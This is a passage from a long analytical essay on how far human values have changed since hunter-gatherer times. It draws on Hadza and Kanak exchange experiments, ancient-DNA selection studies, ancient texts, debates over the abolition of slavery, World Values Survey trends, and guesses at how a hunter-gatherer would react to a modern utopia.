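It is also hard to know what the game measures. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half the money. Henrich and his colleagues, quoted in *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* (Baratgin, Godin and Jamet, 2022), explain that a gift in these societies creates a strong obligation to repay it. The giver can ask for repayment at a bad time, and someone who cannot repay becomes his inferior. An Au player who turned down 60% of the money may have wanted to avoid owing a favour rather than to protest unfairness.

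Although the Hadza divide their food almost evenly, they made fairly low offers in the ultimatum game. In camp, someone without meat can demand a share from someone who has it, but a player in the game could only accept or reject the offer. Perhaps the Hadza share largely because their neighbours insist. This fits Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's view that much of the equality in such societies comes from people looking after their own interests.

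Kristopher Smith and Coren Apicella asked Hadza to rank their campmates by character. People broadly agreed on how much generosity and hard work contribute to good character, but they disagreed about which campmates were generous, honest or good people overall. They agreed more about who worked hard and who hunted well. This may be because a hunter can be generous to his sister's family and look stingy to the people at the next fire, whereas everyone can see whether he comes home with an antelope. People who live in the same camp and broadly agree on what makes someone good can still disagree about who is good, so a quarrel between a visitor to utopia and her hosts wouldn't necessarily mean that their values differ.

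### Biscuits and lighters among the Hadza

*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) compares Hadza with other Hadza, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different peoples. It studies the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one already has it. In a classic experiment from 1989, some people received a coffee mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, while others received the chocolate and could swap it for the mug. About 90% of both groups kept what they had, though people who could freely choose either item were evenly divided. Economists usually explain this by loss aversion, the idea that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases.

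The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. The camps near the village of Mangola are close to the safari parks. About one carload of tourists a week visited the area in the high season in 1995, but by 2010 there were 10 to 20. The Hadza there sell bows and arrows, earn money by taking tourists hunting, and buy food and alcohol in the village. Tour companies seldom try to reach Hadza elsewhere around the lake because finding a camp may take days of off-road driving.

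Apicella tested 91 adults in 2010, 46 in the camps near Mangola and 45 in the isolated ones. Each person received one of two packets of biscuits and could swap it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. The researchers chose at random which item each person received first.

Because of this, people who feel no special attachment to what they hold should swap about half the time, whatever their tastes. Suppose one lighter is red and the other blue, and 70 people out of 100 prefer red. Fifty people get the red one, and the 15 who prefer blue will swap. The other fifty get the blue one, and the 35 who prefer red will swap. That makes 50 swaps out of 100.

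The isolated Hadza swapped 53% of the time, close enough to half that the difference could be chance, while the Hadza near Mangola swapped only 25% of the time. If nobody gave up the item they liked better, about half of the people near Mangola who had the item they liked less kept it.

Migration probably doesn't explain the whole difference in how often people swapped, even if some of the Hadza most attached to their belongings moved to Mangola to be near the shops. Nearly all such people would have had to move, and an earlier study of Hadza friendships suggests that few did, since only 3.8% of the ties among the Mangola camps and the camps west of the lake linked the two areas. People in the most remote camps also swapped about as often as those in the isolated camps nearer the village. If possessive people were leaving for Mangola, we would expect less swapping in the most remote camps,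 because the journey is hardest from there and more of them would have stayed.

Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that trade itself caused the change. The tourists also brought new goods and paid for work, and the Hadza could watch how Westerners treated each other. A study of sports-card traders found no endowment effect among the most experienced ones. People with almost no market experience and people with a lot of it behaved alike, which is odd if more contact with markets simply makes people more attached to things.

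Hadza sharing customs could explain why the isolated group swapped so freely. If a man has two knives, someone with none will ask for one, and the researchers compare this sharing to a tax of nearly 100%. People have little reason to become attached to a spare they will soon have to give away. Some captive monkeys and apes do show the endowment effect, so people may inherit the capacity for it, and hunter-gatherer life may suppress it.

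If the two groups were alike before the tourist boom, the preference changed in about 15 years at most. The people tested near Mangola were 39 years old on average, so most of them had grown up before the boom and would have changed as adults. That would be much faster than the changes in values that Morris and Hanson describe, which took thousands of years. But nobody ran the experiment in 1995, so the groups may already have differed then, and with only eight camps, a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

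### A gift from a foreigner

Baratgin and colleagues think the experiment mostly measures manners. French children learn that "giving is giving and taking back is stealing". If a teacher gives a French student a pen and later offers to swap it for sweets, the student may keep the pen because it seems rude to hand back a present. Among the Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, a gift starts a series of exchanges that keeps a relationship going, so an offer to swap isn't strange.

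The Kanak also know French manners, because they attend French schools from an early age. Baratgin and colleagues could therefore test whether Kanak people behave differently depending on who is offering the swap. They recruited 270 Kanak and 90 French adults and divided them into four groups of 90. In each group, 30 people simply said which of two items they preferred, and were split about evenly. The other 60 received one item and could later swap it for the other:

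| Participants | Experimenter and language | Items | Share who swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | pen or sweets | 17% |
| Kanak | French | pen or sweets | 18% |
| Kanak | Kanak, speaking a Kanak language | pen or sweets | 50% |
| Kanak | Kanak, speaking a Kanak language, in the participants' community | woven mat or fruit-tree seedling | 45% |

The Kanak behaved almost exactly like the French when the experimenter was French, and showed no endowment effect when she was Kanak. Both Kanak groups met in the same training centre and received the same pens and sweets, but the experimenter and the language changed together, so we cannot tell which made the difference. The two experimenters may also have differed in other ways, such as how friendly they seemed.

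The Hadza result may have a similar explanation. According to the *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues 2013), Apicella ran the experiment on her last day in each camp, when she normally gave people knives, pots and other thank-you presents. In one version she handed over the item and said, "This is a gift for you." The Hadza near Mangola had met far more Westerners and may have learned how Westerners expect people to treat a present, while the isolated Hadza may have followed their own customs, in which people readily pass things on to one another.

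Apicella also used a version that should have made the item seem less like a personal gift. She put both items on the ground and tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the participant, who touched neither until after choosing. The gap between the two groups of Hadza was about 21 percentage points in this version, compared with 32 when she handed the item over. Manners might explain the drop, though it could also be chance. Some of the remaining gap might also be due to manners, since people still knew they were getting a present from a departing guest.

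How fast we think preferences can change depends partly on why people decline to swap their belongings. If Baratgin and colleagues are right, a Kanak woman's willingness to swap a pen can depend on who is asking, so it could change in an afternoon. The Hadza near Mangola may likewise have learned to behave differently with foreigners while feeling the same about their belongings. A Hadza experimenter could help settle this by offering the swaps near Mangola. If people then swapped half the time, it would probably mean they had learned to act differently with foreigners, whereas if they still kept what they had, they had probably become more attached to things.

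### Broad values and specific preferences

The research on the seven kinds of praised behaviour and the finding that people everywhere make allowances for self-defence both concern broad values. They suggest that a woman from 20,000 years ago would recognise much of what her hosts in a utopia admire. They do not show whose claims she would put first, which the designers would need to know to decide, for example, whether families may look after their own before anyone else. The research on intentions concerns the narrower question of how people apply a value they share. The Hadza and the residents of Los Angeles both think that people should answer for the harm they do, but they disagree about when an accident is an excuse.

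The experiments with money, biscuits and lighters measured specific preferences in unusual situations. Such preferences can differ within one people and perhaps within one person, so they are weak evidence that deeper values have changed. A woman near Mangola might refuse to swap her lighter and still despise a hunter who hides meat from his neighbours. Better evidence would come from finding out whether people in her camp still divide meat as their parents did, and whether anyone who keeps it all for himself still feels ashamed.

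## How far human biology and values have changed over time

Those experiments studied people living today, so they show how much values vary between societies but not how much they have changed. Measuring change requires evidence from different dates. DNA from old skeletons shows how human biology has changed since farming began, written records going back about 5,000 years show what some people wanted, and surveys since 1981 show what people say they value.

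### Natural selection since farming began

Tooby and Cosmides allowed for the possibility of simple genetic changes since farming began. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) have now measured some of them in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people from the same region. The woman from Ohalo II would have lived in that region, slightly before their earliest samples.

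A gene variant can become more common through natural selection, because it helps its carriers leave more children. It can also spread because carriers move in from elsewhere, or because a few carriers in a small village happen to have large families. Migration is the biggest problem for researchers trying to detect selection in Europe, since farmers from Anatolia and later herders from the steppe replaced much of the population.

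To separate selection from migration and chance, Akbari and colleagues use the genetic similarity between each person and every other to predict how common a variant should be among that person's people. They then ask whether knowing when the person lived improves the prediction. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s·t + g

Here p is how common the variant is, a is a constant, t is the date, g is the part that relatedness explains, and s is the strength of selection. If migration and chance explain all of the change in p, s should be close to zero. Without the correction for relatedness, the frequency of variants linked to height seems to have changed enormously over time, but with it there is no significant change.

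Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection almost certainly acted, compared with 21 in the best earlier study. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, enough to raise a variant from 10% of the population's gene copies to about 33% in 10,000 years. But steady selection accounts for only about 2% of all the changes in variants' frequencies.

Many of the clearest cases of genetic change involve disease, diet or skin colour. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected people against some infection. Another, which makes tuberculosis much more likely, rose to about 9% and then fell to 3%. Strongly selected variants were several times more likely than comparable ones to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but no more likely to affect psychiatric traits.

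Evidence from the rest of the world is more limited. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signals of selection.

### What genetic scores say about behaviour

Thousands of tiny genetic changes could still add up to a change in behaviour. Geneticists look for this with polygenic scores. They add up the variants a person carries, giving each a weight that reflects how strongly it goes with some trait among living people. Akbari and colleagues calculated how the average scores in their region changed over 10,000 years:

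| Trait the score predicts today | Change, in standard deviations of modern scores |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |

Nobody in Stone Age Europe smoked tobacco or went to school, so these variants must have spread for some other reason. Many of the variants linked to more schooling are also linked to a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people stored fat. Most of the rise in the scores for income, schooling and test results came before about 2,000 years ago, and in 20th-century Iceland selection instead lowered the score for schooling.

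Akbari and colleagues tried to rule out migration as an explanation. They repeated the analysis for schooling with weights from East Asian studies, because East Asia has a separate population history, and again with weights from comparisons within families. Both analyses supported selection, though the family evidence was weaker. Selection therefore probably favoured these variants, but the results do not show how the people who carried them behaved.

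*Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why that second step is so hard. The paper discusses groups of living people, but most of its reasons apply to ancient people too. Geneticists have found only some of the variants that affect any complex trait, and the others may have changed in the opposite direction. A breeder can compare two strains of wheat by growing them in the same field, but nobody can raise Ice Age and modern children in the same environment to see which differences are genetic.

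The scores also depend on the environments of the people geneticists studied, because, as *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* points out, each variant's weight is an average over those environments. A variant that helps a girl sit still in a classroom might have a quite different effect on a girl growing up among hunter-gatherers. Even among living people, *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* finds that scores for behavioural and social traits carry over to other populations less well than scores for more directly biological traits.

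Even if we took the scores at face value, a change of 0.74 standard deviations would mean that about 23% of people today score lower than the average person did 10,000 years ago. The scores also predict behaviour only loosely. If a score explained 10% of the variation in a trait, the trait would have changed by only 0.74 × √0.1, or about 0.23 standard deviations, and about 41% of people today would fall below the old average. Variants that geneticists have not yet found could make the real change larger or smaller.

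So the woman's band might have been somewhat more restless or anxious, on average, than a modern village. Nothing in the DNA suggests that its members had a different set of motives from ours. Genes also change too slowly to explain recent moral reversals. In the 200 years or so since Britain abolished its slave trade, a variant selected at the median strength would have risen in frequency from 10% to about 10.3%.

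### Three old texts and some old customs

In the 18th century BC, a Babylonian schoolboy named Iddin-Sin wrote to his mother to complain that his clothes got worse every year while other boys' clothes got better. He said the son of his father's assistant had two new outfits. That boy's mother loved him even though he was adopted, he wrote, while his own mother seemed not to love him.

The *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in a version of roughly the same age, follows a king who looks for a way to live forever after his closest friend dies. A tavern keeper tells him that the gods kept eternal life for themselves. She advises him to eat well, dance, wear clean clothes, and enjoy his wife and the child who holds his hand. A utopia where people live for centuries would offer Gilgamesh much of what he wanted, and people today still enjoy the pleasures the tavern keeper lists.

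The third text, a letter from June of 1 BC, is more painful to read. Hilarion, who was working in Alexandria, wrote it to Alis, probably his wife. He asked her to look after their little one and promised to send money as soon as he was paid. She had sent word asking him not to forget her, and he asked how he could forget her. He told her that if she had a baby while he was away, she should keep a boy but throw out a girl.

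Hilarion loved his family, yet he was evidently willing to abandon a newborn daughter. Poverty may explain why he didn't want another child, but it doesn't fully explain why he would have kept a son. People who shared his broad values could rank a daughter's life far above or far below the cost of raising her.

Other customs are at least as foreign to us. At Ur in southern Mesopotamia, around 2500 BC, mourners buried more than 70 attendants in one royal pit, most of them women in fine jewellery. We don't know whether the attendants went willingly. The laws of Hammurabi, from Iddin-Sin's century, set the death penalty for anyone who hides a runaway slave.

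These texts probably make ancient people seem more like us than they were. Modern writers quote the schoolboy's letter, which is funny and familiar, far more often than the thousands of tablets that list sheep or record omens from the livers of sacrificed animals. The texts also come from farming states where few people could write, so they aren't direct evidence about hunter-gatherers. They do show that jealousy over clothes, grief for a friend and fear of being forgotten have lasted for 2,000 to 4,000 years, even as beliefs about how slaves and infants may be treated changed enormously.

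### Whether the Greeks were uneasy about slavery

Aristotle's *Politics*, from the 4th century BC, reports that some people thought slavery was unnatural and, because it rested on force, unjust. Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature. The orator Alcidamas, a contemporary of Plato, is supposed to have said that nature had made nobody a slave. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that wherever we find defences of slavery, somebody must also have been questioning it.

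If Greek slave-owners needed a false theory to feel comfortable, they may have shared our objection to slavery and hidden it from themselves. Our disagreement with them would then be mostly about facts, like the one about the widow and the poisoned well. Showing Aristotle that no one is naturally fit for slavery would have removed his excuse for accepting it.

But Aristotle routinely answered opposing views, so his reply to critics of slavery shows only that they existed. The average owner may never have heard the theory that some people are slaves by nature, and he didn't need it if he cared little about the woman who ground his flour. Brown also says that ancient people regarded slavery as a misfortune that could happen to anyone. A Greek could dread slavery and pity slaves without thinking it should be abolished, much as we pity people who go bankrupt.

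Roman law is even harder to reconcile with the idea of a hidden objection to slavery. Roman jurists said openly that slavery was against natural law but allowed by the customs of nations, and owners kept slaves for many centuries anyway, without needing Aristotle's mistake to justify it. Correcting such mistakes would therefore not reliably have turned slave-owners into abolitionists. The ancient texts are evidence that people could have known slavery was wrong, since some did, but not that most people secretly agreed.

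### Old events and present attitudes

Economists have tried to measure how long the past affects what people value. In the best-known of these persistence studies, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors lived where slavers raided most heavily trust other people less today. Morgan Kelly objected that the result loses its statistical significance without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. But those respondents make up about a quarter of the sample, which is a lot to treat as exceptions.

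Effects in this kind of research tend to be small. A difference of one standard deviation in some historical cause typically goes with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in attitudes today, which on its own would account for about 1% of the differences between people. The small effects suggest that local differences fade as people move, marry and copy their neighbours. But the method compares places within a region, so it can't detect a change that affected all of them. If Christianity changed what every Italian thought about abandoning infants, a comparison of Italian cities would miss it.

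### Four decades of surveys

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. For each of 40 questions they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated how far apart the countries' averages were. The countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40. These were some of the largest changes from the first round of the survey to the last:

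| Question | Increase in the spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Can homosexuality be justified? | 141% |
| Can prostitution be justified? | 94% |
| Can euthanasia be justified? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | 42% |

When the survey was first run in Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in children. By the most recent round, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. It was more common for values to change in some countries and stay stable in others than to move in opposite directions. Average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more favourable to individual freedom, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

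Across all 40 questions, the typical country moved away from the world's middle position by only about 0.003 per round, or less than 2% of the scale over seven rounds. On the seven questions that diverged most, the gap grew mainly in the first five rounds and then levelled off. The divergence doesn't seem to come from the survey adding more unusual countries, because Jackson and Medvedev found the same trend in 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s.

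Countries with similar incomes gave similar answers throughout, which fits both Morris's theory and Hanson's idea that wealth loosens the rules of farming societies. But neighbouring countries also became more alike over time, which suggests that people copy those around them. If so, equally rich families in distant places, such as Lahore and Perth, could still disagree about divorce.

The survey shows values changing within a single lifetime, but mostly at the level of particular judgements. An Australian father who no longer lists obedience may still be furious when his son ignores him. Answers diverged most on questions about sex, death and authority within the family. A hunter-gatherer and her hosts in a utopia would have to settle the same questions, and modern countries with hospitals, schools and mobile phones still disagree about them.

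### How likely the end of slavery was

If people turned against slavery because they learned something, a chief who owned slaves could learn it too, and might then endorse a utopia without slaves. If people's values merely drifted, we could still prefer our values, but the chief would have no particular reason to adopt them. The historical dispute, however, has mostly been about how likely abolition was.

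In the late 1780s a small group in London began campaigning against Britain's slave trade. Within a few years people all over the country were signing petitions and refusing to eat sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Brown points out in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the campaign began when the trade was at its height, and that people had long known about its cruelty without doing anything.

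Brown thinks the American Revolution was decisive. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so slavery became a political weapon. Quakers, who had begun to treat slaveholding as a failure to live as a Quaker should, then took their case against slavery to the wider public. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the end of slavery was "very unlikely", but elsewhere he says he is not calling it unlikely, only denying that it was a natural result of modernisation.

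The philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Brown stresses the unusual historical moment, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. MacAskill's favourite activist is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker with dwarfism who staged strange public protests against slave-owners decades before the movement began. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill's account leaves out the revolts, the American Civil War, the money governments paid to slave-owners, and the many societies that did without slaves.

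The revolts seem to have mattered in Parliament as well as in the Caribbean. Leon-Ablan finds in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* that members of parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had had revolts. Slaves had wanted freedom all along, so this change in votes didn't require anyone to adopt new values.

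Those who think abolition was likely usually start with economics. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery once its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable. Later historians checked the figures and found that slavery was still profitable. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who freed their slaves because slavery had become unprofitable.

A better argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if slavery had ended for unrelated reasons during the Industrial Revolution, in the country where that revolution began. Brown accepts that historians have not settled how the two were connected. He also suggests, without quite believing it, that economic growth gave political power to people who were rich enough to vote but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners.

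Machines might also have made slaves useless eventually. Brown replies that owners have used slaves as soldiers, servants and officials and exploited them sexually, and would have continued to do so. 20th-century history supports his view, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had industrial economies and still forced millions of people to work.

Brown argues convincingly that slavery was not dying out by itself. It is harder to show that nobody else would have ended it, because we can't learn from one successful campaign how many others might have succeeded. If the London committee had failed in 1787, reformers could have tried again during another hundred years of cheap newspapers, wider voting rights and slave revolts.

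If several societies with little contact had grown rich and then abolished slavery, we would think abolition was likely. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. Several northern American states did begin abolishing it before Britain ended even its slave trade, and slaves in Haiti freed themselves in the 1790s. But those states had Quakers and ideas in common with Britain, and Haiti's revolution grew out of France's, so none of these cases is really independent.

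Robert Wiblin suggested to Brown that we could look at related campaigns instead. If campaigns for women, sailors and prisoners had started separately, they probably had a common cause. But Brown thinks the campaign for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that disgust at whipping slaves helped turn people against whipping sailors. One lucky success could then have produced much of what looks like a general trend.

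### Learning and drift

Whether people learned that slavery was wrong is a separate question from how likely abolition was. People can learn something through luck, as doctors did when mould happened to land in Alexander Fleming's dish and he discovered penicillin. And if factories had made slavery unprofitable, and people had then come to despise it only for that reason, abolition would have been likely without anyone learning that slavery was wrong.

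Some of the change clearly came from learning. An old justification for slavery was that slaves were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. By the mid-18th century, people increasingly saw this as a convenient fiction. Abolitionists also showed the public the conditions at sea, most famously with a diagram of 454 people packed into the hold of the slave ship *Brookes*.

But facts alone were evidently not enough to bring about abolition. Plenty of people learned about the trade, called it horrible and did nothing. And nearly all the Europeans who opposed slavery still believed that Africans were inferior in some way, a false belief that had helped to justify slavery. So we cannot explain abolition just by saying that people corrected their mistakes.

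Brown's explanation is that anyone who thought about slavery could see it was wrong, but people became more willing to act on that. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks we know is cruel but do anyway. On this account, people mostly began to live by something they already believed, rather than learning something new or drifting to different values. That would support the view that human values are stable. It also poses a problem for Morris, who asked whether 5,000 years of slave societies could all have been wrong.

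It may also be too generous. Many people who eat meat sincerely deny that anything is wrong with it, and many slave-owners probably thought the same of slavery. A Briton of 1750 who felt a little uneasy about slave-grown sugar valued a slave's freedom less than his great-grandson did. The great-grandson had grown up in a country proud of having abolished slavery and may never have heard a good argument on either side, so his stronger feeling looks more like drift, even if in the right direction.

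### Nine centuries of text

Some AI researchers have tried to model moral change directly because they worry that AI systems trained on present-day opinion will entrench people's current mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 18 versions of the language model Llama 3 on texts written between 1221 and 2022, with a small and a large version for each century. They gave the models thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers.

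These models stand in for people of the past. In one test, an AI system learns from each century's model in turn and has to keep up as the answers change. In another, it has to anticipate the changes, and it scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries.

The models trained on historical texts are rough stand-ins for people of the past. More than 99% of the documents are in English, and they record the opinions of people who could write and whose work survived. Llama 3 was also trained on a vast amount of modern text before it was trained on anything medieval, so the 13th-century model's answers may partly resemble a modern person's. The texts start about 10,000 years after farming began, so they don't record what hunter-gatherers valued before farming.

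A deeper problem is that the scoring counts whatever came later as progress. If slavery returned in the next century, an AI that had already learned to approve of it would score well. In the texts that Qiu and colleagues collected, religion becomes more prominent up to the 16th century and then declines steeply. A system that predicted both changes would score well on both, whether or not either improved people's values.

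## Which parts of a modern utopia hunter-gatherers would welcome or reject

Old texts and modern surveys record what people valued in societies that existed. To guess how a hunter-gatherer would react to a society nobody has built, we need to compare what its designers would put in it with how hunter-gatherers live.

### What modern utopias contain

The AI researcher Richard Ngo hopes that people will cure disease and ageing, and have whatever goods they need without working for them. He also hopes that nobody will suffer violence or coercion, and that people will choose their own goals and lovers. He can imagine people opting into social roles that now depend on their sex, though he hesitates to call this a clear improvement. He considers preventing animal suffering a major priority. In the longer run, people might live in virtual worlds, link their minds together or edit their own desires,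 and he is undecided about how far they should go.

Ngo complains that lists like this usually concern individuals, although most people say relationships make their lives meaningful. He thinks people in the West may be poorer in relationships than ever before. He quotes Aldous Huxley's novel *Island*, in which 15 to 25 couples form a club and everybody in it adopts everybody else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme world in his book *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, AI in this world could do almost anything better than people could. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit knowledge into their brains, so nobody would need to exercise or study. Bostrom calls such a society post-instrumental, and he worries mainly about what people would live for.

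Carlsmith warns that most pictures of utopia are far too small. One of his friends hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith would rather start from the best moments people have had and imagine going much further in the same direction, but this leaves very little to picture. A hunter-gatherer deciding whether to move would need something more definite, like the features on Ngo's list. Someone from a small mobile band would probably react to them roughly as follows:

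| Likely reaction | Features of the utopia |
|---|---|
| Welcome | Children who survive, medicine, plenty of food, protection from violent men, freedom to come and go |
| Puzzlement | Living for centuries, tasks that nobody needs done, concern for the suffering of animals, altered minds |
| Rejection, at least by many | Wealth that people keep to themselves, neighbours who are all strangers, the end of hunting, a world without spirits, no right to take revenge and, for many men, equality of the sexes |

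### Children who survive

The evidence is strongest for medicine. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, collected the best available records of deaths among peoples with little or no access to it. These are their figures for three of them, including the Ache of Paraguay when they still lived in the forest:

| | Ju/'hoansi | Hadza | Ache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who live to 15 | 59% | 57% | 66% |
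| Life expectancy at birth | 36 years | 34 years | 37 years |
| Further years expected at age 45 | 20 | 24 | 21 |

Life expectancy among hunter-gatherers was low, at 36, because so many died as children. Those who grew up most often died at around 72. In rich countries today, fewer than 1% of children die before they are 15.

If a Hadza woman has four children, each with a 57% chance of living to 15, the chance that all four will reach that age is about 11%, and on average she will lose 1.7 of them. The woman from 20,000 years ago who has buried two children is therefore quite ordinary. It is hard to imagine her objecting to a hospital that could have saved them.

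However, medicine would not have saved all the Ache children. Thomson and Halstead report in *Violence Before Agriculture* that people killed 14% of Ache boys and 23% of Ache girls before the age of ten, partly because the Ache sacrificed children in their rituals for the dead. If those figures describe the same children as Gurven and Kaplan's, killings caused more than half of all deaths before 15. An Ache mother might love the utopia because no one there would think of killing a child, while an elder might feel that its inhabitants did not bury their dead properly.

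Plenty of food would also be welcome, though some writers claim that hunter-gatherers already have it. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky says that Wikipedia's statement that hunter-gatherers are mostly well fed seems to rest on one textbook sentence, which cites no evidence. He also notes that men averaged less than 5 feet 3 inches in six of the seven forager societies with height figures, compared with 5 feet 9 inches in the United States. Height depends on genes and infections as well as food, so this is only a rough sign of hunger. But each year about 15% of the people in Hadza camps take up a more settled life with more farmed food, according to an estimate in *Oral health in transition*.

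None of this shows that hunter-gatherers are unhappy, since people can enjoy their lives and still want their children to stop dying. Karnofsky found no systematic evidence about their mental health, but one of his readers sent him a study that reported high happiness among the Hadza.

### Work that nobody needs

Some hunter-gatherers worked long hours. The Ju/'hoansi worked well over 40 hours a week, including cracking nuts, carrying water, mending tools and minding children, and the Ache worked nearly 70. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins made hunter-gatherers famous for working very little, based partly on a figure of 12 to 19 hours a week for the Ju/'hoansi. The anthropologist Robert Kelly, whom Karnofsky quotes, explains that this figure counted only the time they spent finding food in the bush. Some of Sahlins's Australian figures came from nine adults without dependents who foraged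 for a few days as an experiment.

The longer figures are not directly comparable with a 40-hour job either, because office workers also cook, clean and look after children at home. It is also often hard to say what counts as work. Karnofsky imagines an anthropologist from another planet who sees people chatting in an office and concludes that they have plenty of leisure. So we don't know whether modern people work less than the Ju/'hoansi did, but a utopia where nobody had to do chores would save a hunter-gatherer a lot of labour.

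A hunter-gatherer would probably be delighted never to carry firewood again. Hunting is different because it gives people a way to provide for others as well as food for themselves. In a Hadza camp, men hunt large game and collect honey, women gather tubers and berries, and people share what they bring back, especially meat, according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*. A man who kills an antelope helps feed the whole camp. If he killed one in Bostrom's utopia, his neighbours could admire his aim, but they wouldn't need the meat.

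Bostrom suggests that AI could design challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions another of his ideas, that a friend could give someone a purpose by requiring that person, and nobody else, to do something for her. For example, a hunter's sister might say that she will eat only meat he has killed. This might work if she really preferred it, but if she only wanted to keep him busy, he might find the task contrived and get little satisfaction from it.

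The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that part of what makes a life meaningful is producing something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. A hunter used to feeding a camp would probably side with Metz. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against the pleasures of his utopia. A woman who has gone hungry most winters might find that easy, since keeping her children fed would matter more to her than her brother's pride in hunting.

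The utopia might not allow hunting. If its designers share Ngo's concern for animals, they could provide meat made without animals and robots for people to hunt. A hunter could admire antelopes and know their habits better than most zoologists, yet not see their pain as a reason to stop. He might find the designers' concern odd, and resent it once they stopped him from hunting. Plenty of modern people would side with him, since most of them eat animals that had far worse lives than a wild antelope.

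### Sharing and strangers

Many people from camps like those of the Hadza would dislike a utopia in which some had much more than others and kept it. Designers of utopias mostly hope that everyone will have plenty, but that creates a less obvious problem. If every household has a machine that makes knives, nobody will ask a neighbour for one. Neighbours then have one less reason to visit each other, and the person who would have given the knife loses the chance to ask for something in return next month.

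Some people would welcome this. Kelly notes that hunter-gatherers don't share food equally and that women may eat less meat than men. A woman whose share had always depended on a hunter's mood might much prefer to get her food from a machine. She would still need another way to be useful to her neighbours if she wanted them to keep visiting.

Strangers are a problem for a different reason. A Hadza camp has 20 to 30 people, usually from two or three unrelated families, and moves every six to eight weeks. Hadza live with only about one in five of their campmates again the next year. So they are used to changes of company, and because they can leave a camp whenever they like, they would expect to be able to leave neighbours they disliked.

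Only about 1,000 people speak the Hadza language, so a new neighbour is likely to be a relative of someone a Hadza person already knows. A Hadza visitor to a city of ten million would not know whom to ask whether the man next door was generous or dangerous. Huxley's clubs would suit her better. One of his characters describes a club of about 20 couples, 40 or 50 children, and a few grandparents, which is roughly the size of four Hadza camps. She might object only that its members were not her relatives.

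### Men, women and the right to lead

Many writers have described hunter-gatherer men and women as equals. The World Economic Forum's *Were our ancestors more gender equal than us?* (2015) infers from living hunter-gatherers that our ancestors were "highly egalitarian", even in relations between the sexes. If so, equality between men and women in a modern utopia would not surprise hunter-gatherers.

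The evidence that Karnofsky considers best in *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad* is much less encouraging. In a table published in 1986, the archaeologist Brian Hayden and three colleagues compared 33 hunter-gatherer societies. Women apparently could not become leaders in 25 of them, and had little or no say in the band's affairs in 19. Only six societies avoided both restrictions. The Ju/'hoansi were one, but even they had taboos against women hunting. The Agta of the Philippines came out as one of the most equal.

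Karnofsky also noticed that writers who call a society equal sometimes describe things that sound unequal. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull wrote that a woman among the Mbuti was in no way a man's social inferior, but also that the Mbuti considered a certain amount of wife-beating good and expected the wife to fight back. Among the Ache, both sexes took part in the band's decisions, but some men had more personal power than any woman.

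Karnofsky may make too much of the lack of female leaders. If nobody in a band can give orders, excluding women from leadership matters less than it would in a kingdom. But this doesn't explain why women had so little say in the affairs of more than half of the bands, though ethnographers may have missed some of what women said in private.

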